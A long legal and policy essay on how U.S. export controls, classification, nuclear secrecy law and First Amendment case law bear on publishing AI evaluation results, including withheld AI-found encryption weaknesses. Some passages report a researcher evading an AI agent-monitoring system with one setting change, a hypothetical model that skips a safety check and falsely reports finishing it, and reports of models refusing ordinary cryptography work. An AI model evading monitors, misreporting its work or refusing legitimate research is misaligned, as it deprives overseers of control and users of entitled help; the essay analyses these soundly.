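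One test result quickly led to the shutdown of a product used around the world. Evaluators may now hesitate to tell the government about minor weaknesses, and developers may want more control over what evaluators can report and to whom. If a developer gets that control through a veto over publication, BIS can more easily restrict the evaluator's findings.

### Later threats to use export controls

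Officials have since described the June letter as a tool they could use on other developers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, since President Trump's June executive order set up only a voluntary system for sharing models before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

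Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, and handles the government's relations with AI companies. In October, he was asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line. He said they were, according to Stan, and cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology.

The threat of an export-control letter can be enough to make a company limit a release. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and no export order against OpenAI has become public. In September an ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

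Michael's remarks might help the next company that goes to court. Section 744.22(b) concerns diversion to foreign military intelligence, not cooperation with the U.S. government, so a developer could argue that the stated risk was a pretext for punishing it. The government would probably answer that refusing to repair weak safeguards makes diversion more likely, which is close to what officials said about Anthropic in June.

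## Classified testing, voluntary withholding and the government's power to stop publication

The fundamental research exclusion protects researchers only from export controls. An evaluator whose work qualifies may still be unable to publish, usually because she or the developer has agreed to keep something secret. Without such an agreement, the government generally needs a court order to stop her and would struggle to get one unless the finding concerned nuclear weapons.

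### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above it, after consulting other officials.

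The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

A developer can refuse to hand over a model early but can't opt out of having it assessed. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA makes the designation through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

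The order contains little about publication. It makes early access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", listed alongside confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property. In that context, the requirements look mainly like government promises to protect the developer's secrets, but the agencies could also write them to stop a developer from revealing what the government found.

Trump also wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. That wording covers models, not papers about them. The order also doesn't give anyone a right to enforce it in court, and it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so Commerce could still use export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

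### A testing framework that remains secret

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

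The reviews seem to go beyond hacking. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that in August officials told executives from the largest developers that the government would check whether new models could help make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Trump's order mentions only cyber capabilities, so the biological reviews must rest on the unpublished framework, some other authority or the companies' consent. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt. An executive at one company thought the exemption made no sense, since those models can be just as dangerous.

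Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational or that any company had supplied a model through it.

By December the government was apparently restricting models as well as measuring them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether their developers agreed with the government's concerns or gave way for fear of a letter like Anthropic's.

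In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticised the design because the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, without an outside reviewer to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. This could make the results more reliable, but it wouldn't make them public.

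### What participants may still publish

Because the framework's terms are secret, a developer's or evaluator's freedom to publish has to be inferred from the order and the ordinary rules on classified information:

| Information | May a participant publish it? |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own tests | Yes, unless it has promised the government otherwise |
| Results of an outside evaluator's own tests | As far as her agreement with the developer allows |
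| Questions or methods from the classified benchmark | No |
| The model's score on that benchmark | Probably not |
| An unclassified warning from the government | Depends on the nondisclosure terms |
| The fact that the NSA has designated the model | Unclear, because the order does not make the designation itself secret |

An evaluator who stays outside the programme is unaffected and keeps the fundamental research exclusion, unless the developer passes down to her any terms that let the government block publication of her results.

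People who join the classified tests accept personal obligations. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to consider which staff will need security clearances. They also warn that companies that don't join may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

Anyone who receives classified information first signs a standard nondisclosure agreement, which requires signers to check with an official before disclosing anything they think might be classified. Much of the NSA's work is in a more restricted category, sensitive compartmented information. It has a separate agreement, which requires signers to submit related writing for government review before publishing it.

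Courts enforce agreements to submit writing for government review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed one but published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

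Suppose the evaluator in California gets a clearance and sees a classified test showing that a certain way of prompting makes models much better at hacking. Six months later she discovers the same thing in her own unclassified work. To publish it, she may have to convince a government reviewer that she found it independently, while a colleague who never joined the programme could post it online. Her employer could partly avoid this problem by assigning different people to the classified and public projects. Her Canadian colleague would almost certainly be on the public one, since foreign citizens are ordinarily not eligible for a clearance.

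The government can also withhold its own unclassified results. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro the month before. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

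An agency can decide what its own employees publish, so officials did not need to classify anything to impose such a pause. It is unclear when the pause would end, because the agencies have to maintain the classified benchmarks as well as develop them and may never finish carrying out the order.

### The encryption weaknesses found in model testing

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were withholding findings from their own tests, in which their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

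Common forms of encryption depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The companies wrote that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. They also posed no immediate threat to the public.

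The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reported that these conversations began in the summer, that the companies told both the NSA and CAISI, and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, an estimate outsiders cannot check.

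The NSA made the first official disclosure on 2 December. It called for operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and mentioned that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat. British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

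Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed but couldn't give all the details yet. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most widely used kinds. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not identify the affected systems and wrote that they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

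The companies withheld only part of what they knew about cryptography. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards, and the companies said the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated.

Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the people responsible have fixed it, and then publish. This is awkward here because the fix means replacing encryption across much of the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer. The companies gave no date for publishing the rest.

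### The reported request to pause

The government may have asked companies to pause research as well as be discreet about it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. He added that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

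On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the accounts of a pause. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could believe that it isn't slowing AI in general and still have asked for a halt in one field.

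The companies also did not confirm or deny the request in their joint statement. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they would have resisted a long halt. But restricting access to the findings is close to part of what the NSA reportedly wanted.

No report identifies a law that would have required the companies to agree. NSDD-189 would not have helped them refuse, because it applies to federally funded research. The voluntary scheme that cryptographers accepted in the early 1980s at least gave authors reasons, where possible, and let them appeal to a committee. No similar arrangement for the companies has been made public.

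### How voluntary government review affects the exclusion

The companies decided not to publish their methods, which made any technology in them subject to the EAR. Some of it may also be on the control list under entry 5E002, which covers certain know-how for developing software that defeats encryption, though a purely mathematical result might be too general to count. A licence exception may allow a company to share listed encryption technology with its own foreign employees.

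Note 2 to section 734.8(b), on voluntary government review, would cover whatever the companies released after such a review. It isn't clear that their consultation was a review of this kind, since neither company has mentioned a manuscript.

If Anthropic sent the NSA a paper, removed the method at the NSA's request and published the rest, the exclusion would cover the published part. The method would stay subject to the EAR because nobody had released it and Anthropic had decided to withhold it.

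The better interpretation is that the main test still applies during the weeks of NSA review, and the exclusion depends on whether the researchers remain free to publish. The alternative is that work under review isn't yet "intended to be published", so the exclusion does not apply until release. But then a researcher would lose protection merely by asking for advice she could ignore, and it would be odd for BIS to discourage scientists from consulting the government.

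For Anthropic's own staff this may make little difference, because they usually need the company's permission to publish anyway. It matters much more to the evaluator in California. Suppose she is free to publish, finds that a model can defeat a common encryption product, and sends the NSA a draft:

- If she asks for comments within 30 days and keeps the final decision, the exclusion should still apply. She can go on discussing the method with her Canadian colleague.
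- If she promises not to publish without the NSA's approval, she has accepted a restriction. She should check the export rules before telling him anything more.

The difference may come down to one sentence in her covering email, so she should write it carefully.

### What officials may classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the main rules for classification. Only the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information for the first time. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified.

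The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, which include cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. An official could fit many dangerous evaluation findings into at least one of these.

Officials may classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government, which is the harder condition to meet. A private company's discovery about a widely used encryption method does not meet that condition just because it alarms the NSA.

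Reporting the discovery to the NSA probably doesn't change this. The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and the NSA did not originate Anthropic's findings. The NSA could classify its own analysis of them, including its opinion of which American systems are at risk, but that would not make Anthropic's laboratory notes secret.

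President Carter's 1978 order was clearer than the current one. It barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless the product revealed classified information the researcher had already received, or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order has no such provision, so researchers have to rely on its general condition about ownership and control.

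An evaluator can lose this protection by working for the government. If the NSA hires her nonprofit to test a model, the nonprofit produces the results "for" the government, and officials can classify them. A contractor or grantee who believes she has discovered something that needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Using classified material in a private project has a similar effect, because anything that reveals the material remains classified.

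The order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This should protect a study of why models flatter their users, but it would do little to protect a method of breaking widely used encryption, which is obviously related to national security.

Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They couldn't properly classify a test result just because it showed that a model the Pentagon had recently bought was unreliable. But outsiders would struggle to prove that this was the reason, since they couldn't see the result.

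The government can also stop publication by imposing a secrecy order on a patent application, as it did with George Davida's in 1978. Such an order can cover an invention the government doesn't own, but only after someone applies for a patent, so an evaluator who only writes a paper doesn't risk one.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear tests of AI

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The government interprets this to mean that a new weapons design is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and that person has never worked for the government. People therefore call such information "born secret".

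A person who discloses Restricted Data can face up to ten years in prison if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or up to life if they intend that result. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

The government has applied the act to private work. In 2001 the Energy Department announced that some information about a laser process for enriching uranium was Restricted Data, although Silex, an Australian company, had developed the process privately.

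An AI model could produce Restricted Data by combining public physics in a new way. If it derived a correct warhead detail that was still secret, the answer might be legally secret as soon as it appeared. No court appears to have ruled on this for AI output, but the definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" regardless of who or what produced it.

The evaluator would have trouble knowing that this had happened, because she would need somebody who knew the correct design to mark the answer, and that person would need a clearance. The Energy Department also tells people with clearances not to confirm the accuracy of classified information that appears in public. As in biology, the marking key could therefore be more sensitive than the model's answer.

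Developers have handled this by having the government run the tests. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, evaluated its models for nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

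An independent evaluator can still usefully test a model on nuclear topics without checking its answers against secret information. She could measure how often the model refuses openly dangerous requests, or whether a filter wrongly blocks a student's question about reactors. She could publish the results without knowing whether a weapons design would work. If a test unexpectedly produced a plausible new design, she should stop sharing the transcript and get legal advice, because publishing it to find out whether the design works could spread a working one.

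### When a court can stop publication

For findings that are neither classified nor nuclear, the government's main option would be to ask a judge to forbid publication. American courts call this a prior restraint and are very reluctant to allow it.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), which is still good law. The Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint on publication. The justices did not agree on one test, but Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

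The government had more success in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to work out how a hydrogen bomb was designed. When *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article, the Energy Department concluded that it contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

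Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He found that publication would probably violate the Atomic Energy Act and that the likely harm was serious and immediate enough to justify a restraint. He was also influenced by the possibility that a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour could contribute to nuclear war.

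That September, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

Warren's reasoning has little authority as precedent because it came from one trial judge at a preliminary stage and the appeals court never ruled on it. But another judge could follow it, since the Atomic Energy Act provisions Warren applied are still in force and no higher court has decided whether the government may constitutionally treat private ideas about nuclear weapons as secret.

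The encryption weaknesses would be a harder case for the government. Disclosing them might cause enormous damage, but no statute makes every new way of breaking encryption secret from its creation. A 1950 law makes it a crime to publish classified information about government codes, but prosecutors would struggle to show that it covers a company's own discovery about commercial encryption. A publisher could also cite the companies' statement that there was no immediate threat to argue that the damage was not immediate enough to justify an injunction.

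The government would find it even harder to suppress the method for defeating a model's safeguards. It would have to connect that one publication to specific and immediate harm, even though the developer could monitor users, repair the filter or withdraw the model. Tested instructions for spreading a dangerous virus are the kind of finding most likely to persuade a judge to block publication, because nobody could withdraw the virus after its release.

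### Is attack code speech?

Evaluators publish software as well as prose. Two cases on encryption software are usually cited to show that source code is speech, but only one is still binding in any jurisdiction.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and the encryption rules moved to the EAR while his case was under way. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in his favour. It held that requiring a licence for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no firm deadline for a decision or adequate access to the courts.

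The full Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so that decision did not settle the question, although people still cite it as if it did. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. A trial judge dismissed Bernstein's renewed challenge in 2003, after the government indicated it would not enforce the rules against him. Other judges can still find the trial court's earlier rulings that source code is speech persuasive, but they are not bound by them.

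Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That holding still stands and binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the court sent the case back without striking down the licensing rules, because the government had changed them. It added that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses.

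Other courts have used that distinction to uphold restrictions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it. It treated the order as a restriction on what the program did, which made the order easier for the studios to defend. This decision also remains good law.

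The evaluator in California would therefore have a reasonable First Amendment argument for publishing exploit code, but she could not rely on *Bernstein* as binding Ninth Circuit precedent. She would have a stronger argument for publishing an English explanation of the flaw. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is harder to classify, because it may be ordinary English that also works as an instruction to a machine. No court appears to have ruled on such a prompt.

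### Requests and threats

The First Amendment also limits pressure from officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them to punish or suppress speech. The NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had hinted at lenient treatment for insurers that cut ties with the group.

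Under that rule, the NSA can ask a developer to delay a paper and explain why. If an official added that the developer would otherwise receive an export-control letter, the request would be much closer to a threat. A court would look at the wording of the request, the official's power over the developer, whether the developer took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences for refusing.

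To win, a developer would need evidence of such a threat, but the discussions usually take place in private. It might also prefer not to sue an agency that could delay its next model. The evaluator might have no case of her own if the government pressured only the developer, which then withheld permission under her contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they cooperated closely with the government over the encryption weaknesses, and none of the reports about the requested pause mentions a penalty for refusing.

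## Arguments for and against keeping evaluation results open

NSDD-189 does not cover most AI evaluations, but officials and developers could still adopt its principle that the government should either classify research or leave it unrestricted. Nobody appears to have made the full case for or against doing so. But people have defended the premises separately, often while arguing about something narrower, such as cryptography or the June order against Anthropic.

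### The case for openness

1. Outsiders must be able to check developers' claims about safety.
2. Most evaluation findings give an attacker little help.
3. Informal control hides who decided to withhold a finding, and why.
4. Classification at least has rules.
5. So officials should classify a dangerous finding or leave it alone, and developers should not ask for a veto.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies need outside checks, and that evaluators should work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. One METR researcher did this at Anthropic for three weeks. The researcher attacked the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents and found that they covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting let an agent avoid them. Anthropic fixed another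 flaw less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

Anthropic didn't need a public report to make that repair, but the public can't rely on a check it knows nothing about. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing a review could give people a false sense of security. Published results can also be too vague to judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises developers for claiming that a model scored "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. These are good reasons to publish methods and evidence, but they don't show that outsiders need every working attack.

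In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) defends open research with an example from the history of cryptography. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the government hold the keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, exposed a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Technology companies had also opposed the chip, so we can't tell how much the flaw influenced that decision.

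The R Street Institute, a think tank, defended the second premise after the June order, arguing that every AI model will have weaknesses that need patching and that this is a normal part of software engineering. But the premise covers only most findings, and one very dangerous finding could do more harm than a thousand harmless ones do good. Supporters of openness can reply that if such findings are rare, restrictions should be rare too.

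After the dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed 785 of its projects on listed pathogens and toxins and judged 10 of them, about 1.3 percent, to be "dual-use research of concern", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). This is only a rough guide to how many AI evaluation results would raise similar concerns, because NIH judged projects, not results. The share in AI may also be higher, since evaluators look for dangerous abilities on purpose.

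R Street also objected that the government had controlled Anthropic's models without published criteria or notice. Such informal control can also affect research findings. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a government testing programme attacked several AI systems at a conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways around safeguards. The government had still not released the results when The Decoder published *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, reportedly for political reasons. By November 2026, CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether anyone had judged these findings dangerous.

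Officials might answer that giving reasons can reveal the secret. If they say they are withholding a flaw in a particular login program, attackers know where to look. Informal cooperation can also be quick, and VandeHei praised the handling of the encryption weaknesses as "smart, proactive thinking". But an agency could name the office that made a decision, its legal authority and the date of the next review without describing the flaw.

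NSDD-189 is based on the fourth premise, and the National Academies' *Export Controls* (2016) urges the government to respect the spirit as well as the letter of the exclusion. Classification rules limit who may classify information and on what grounds, but they rarely cover a private company's discovery. A policy of "classify it or leave it alone" would therefore have let the developers decide how to handle the encryption weaknesses.

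Secret programmes can also lack clear rules. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the June executive order set no criteria for choosing "trusted partners". A defender of openness can argue that if the government needs more power over private findings, it should ask Congress, which would have to define that power in public. This is a good answer in principle, but it would do little about a dangerous finding that an evaluator makes next week.

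### The case for control

1. Attackers can use some findings at once.
2. AI models make expertise cheap.
3. Rivals read what researchers publish.
4. NSDD-189 suited university physics, where a paper was usually a long way from a weapon.
5. So somebody should be able to hold back some unclassified findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the first premise when they kept their methods for attacking encryption secret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has gone further by endorsing government authority over sensitive cryptographic research, according to Grubbs (2026) in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer who opposes such restrictions, also reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that some AI abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories.

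Defenders can use a finding too, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave this as a reason for looking for weaknesses early. But the time gained by looking early helps only if defenders act before attackers do. A company might repair its own website in a day, but hospitals could take months to update their equipment, and an attacker needs to find only one hospital that hasn't finished updating.

In 2013 the Congressional Research Service noted that new techniques had made biology experiments easier to reproduce, and that this called into question whether classification was still the right test for restricting research. AI makes the problem worse for software, because someone who can't follow a paper on breaking into a network can now ask a model to turn it into code.

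If models are that helpful, an attacker could ask one to find the flaw, and suppressing the paper would achieve little. But the model that found the flaw may be unreleased, and the public ones may be weaker or refuse to help. The premise that models are so helpful is less convincing in biology, where a reader still has to do the laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service thought that modifying the flu virus would take additional knowledge and skill even with the published methods.

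Even some supporters of publication worry about rivals. In his letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, Senator Budd wrote that the government couldn't ignore the risk of adversaries stealing American technology. A Semafor columnist argued that the government's guidelines for testing models could give it a head start in cyber attack and defence, and that it would want to keep such information private anyway.

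Goldwasser doubts that secrecy would work for long (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure of dangerous discoveries, but argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal unpublished work, which a ban on publishing wouldn't prevent either. The Corson panel similarly found that little of what the Soviet Union obtained came from open science.

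Still, a few months' lead could be valuable, and publishing results that should have been withheld can't be undone. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that "You can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." This is a better argument for delaying publication than for keeping results secret indefinitely.

The fourth premise is unfair to the people who wrote the policy. The dispute behind NSDD-189 began with cryptography, where a paper can be useful to an attacker almost immediately, and Reagan still left the Corson panel's gray area out of the directive. The volume of findings has changed, since models may now find weaknesses faster than an agency could read about them. But the greater volume also makes it harder for the government to review everything before publication.

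### Two invented findings

Suppose the evaluator in California tests an unreleased model 500 times. In 60 runs, the model skips a safety check and tells her that it has finished it. In a separate project, the same model designs working attacks on remote-access software that thousands of hospitals use, and the maker has no fix yet. The premises apply very differently to the two results:

| Premise | The model deceives its testers | The model designs attacks |
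|---|---|---|
| Outsiders must be able to check | Holds, because other safety tests may depend on the model's honesty | Holds for the result, but not for the attack designs |
| The finding gives attackers little | Mostly holds | Fails until hospitals install a fix |
| Informal control hides who decided | Holds | Holds |
| Classification has rules | True, but officials would have few grounds for using them | True, but the rules probably don't cover a private finding |
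| Attackers can use the finding at once | Fails | Holds until hospitals install a fix |
| Models make expertise cheap | Hardly matters | Holds |
| Rivals read what researchers publish | True, but they mainly learn about a problem they may share | Holds |
| The path to a weapon is now short | Fails | Holds |

The case for publishing how often the model lied is very strong, because the developer has a commercial reason to keep it quiet and anyone planning to use the model needs to know. The evaluator might reasonably withhold some test prompts so that they remain useful, or a trick that reliably makes a company's AI agent lie to its owner, but neither concern justifies withholding the rate itself.

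The public should learn that the model can design such attacks and how the researcher tested it, but only the software's maker needs the designs straight away. She may also have to withhold the software's name, since that alone would show attackers where to look. Most of the reason for restricting these details disappears once nearly all the hospitals have installed a fix. If no fix is possible, the restrictions could be justified for years.

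An official's decision would also depend on what counts as dangerous, and Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, a model is dangerous if it gives adversaries something they can't already get elsewhere, so restricting a model achieves little if a public one can design the same attacks on hospitals. Under the second, a model is dangerous if it has a sensitive ability, whatever other models can do.

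Hoefer takes both seriously but expects agencies to drift toward the second because it is easier to administer. An official applying it doesn't have to know what every other model can do. This is dangerous for evaluators because nearly any advanced model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Skill at deceiving people could be counted as one, which would put even the first finding at risk.

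### What earlier restrictions cost

There is evidence that restrictions harm research. The National Academies estimated that a major university may own 100,000 or more pieces of equipment, some of them controlled. For each controlled item, the university has to keep some foreign students away from it, apply for a licence or buy something worse. Some researchers and administrators have dropped projects to avoid the trouble. The National Academies admitted that these losses are difficult to document, since a project that nobody starts leaves few records.

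Restrictions can also affect international cooperation. During the bird flu dispute, the World Health Organization worried that countries would stop sharing virus samples if they couldn't see all the research done with them. But according to the Congressional Research Service, many American scientists have been willing to register with the government to work with dangerous pathogens, so controls don't always drive researchers out of a field.

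For AI and cryptography, most of the evidence is only days old. Grubbs reports that models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He expects some cryptographers to move to Europe, others to do secretive research at AI companies, and talented foreign students to study elsewhere. These predictions are plausible, though his own field is at stake.

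The benefits of secrecy are even harder to count, because nobody can say how many attacks a withheld paper prevented. A government therefore can't easily show that secrecy did more good than harm.

### Categories, annexes and embargoes

One compromise is to list in advance the kinds of finding that need special handling, so that researchers know the rules before they start. Hoefer identifies the lack of any published standard linking test results to restrictions as the main gap in current policy. The United States has had such a list for biology since 2012, when the White House told agencies to review federally funded work involving seven kinds of experiment on specified pathogens and toxins.

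A list of controlled topics can miss dangers that nobody anticipated. In 2001, researchers working on pest control accidentally discovered how to make mousepox overcome a vaccine, raising fears that the same change could work in smallpox. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the 2012 policy would have covered that study, because the policy applies only to listed pathogens. An AI list that covered attack code and pathogens might similarly miss a new way for models to sabotage their own safety tests.

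A list can also be too broad. In December 2026 Anthropic banned the use of its models to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography, and added safeguards that apply to all customers. The company expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that they may block harmless work in number theory and other mathematics. Those sessions could still make up a large share of cryptographers' use of the models.

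Another option is a public report with a restricted annex. American advisers proposed something similar for the bird flu papers, with the methods available only to approved scientists. The Department of Health and Human Services endorsed the idea, then abandoned it as infeasible for those papers. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, store the details, punish leaks and satisfy other countries' laws. The journal *Nature* said that in future it would not consider cutting key details from a paper or limiting access to them.

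An annex should be easier to manage for AI than for flu research. The evaluator in California needs to reach only the software's maker, the AI developer and perhaps a few government institutes, whereas the flu researchers had potential readers in laboratories and health ministries around the world. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests removing sensitive details that aren't central to a result, or restricting the riskiest reports.

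Charnock and colleagues propose a more detailed plan, in which embedded evaluators would publish a full report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. If the developer failed to deal with a very serious problem, the evaluators could send a largely unredacted version to the government. But if "sensitive information" included flaws that the evaluators had discovered themselves, they could lose the fundamental research exclusion for those findings.

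Readers also have to trust that the annex exists and supports the report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing AI tests, mentions cryptographic commitments as one answer. The evaluator computes a short code from the annex and publishes the code with her report. If she releases the annex years later, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she hasn't changed the annex. The code doesn't show whether her results were right or whether she left out any tests.

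An annex is a poor compromise without a public report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer offers to share information with the government about models that reach dangerous levels, at its own discretion, but does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

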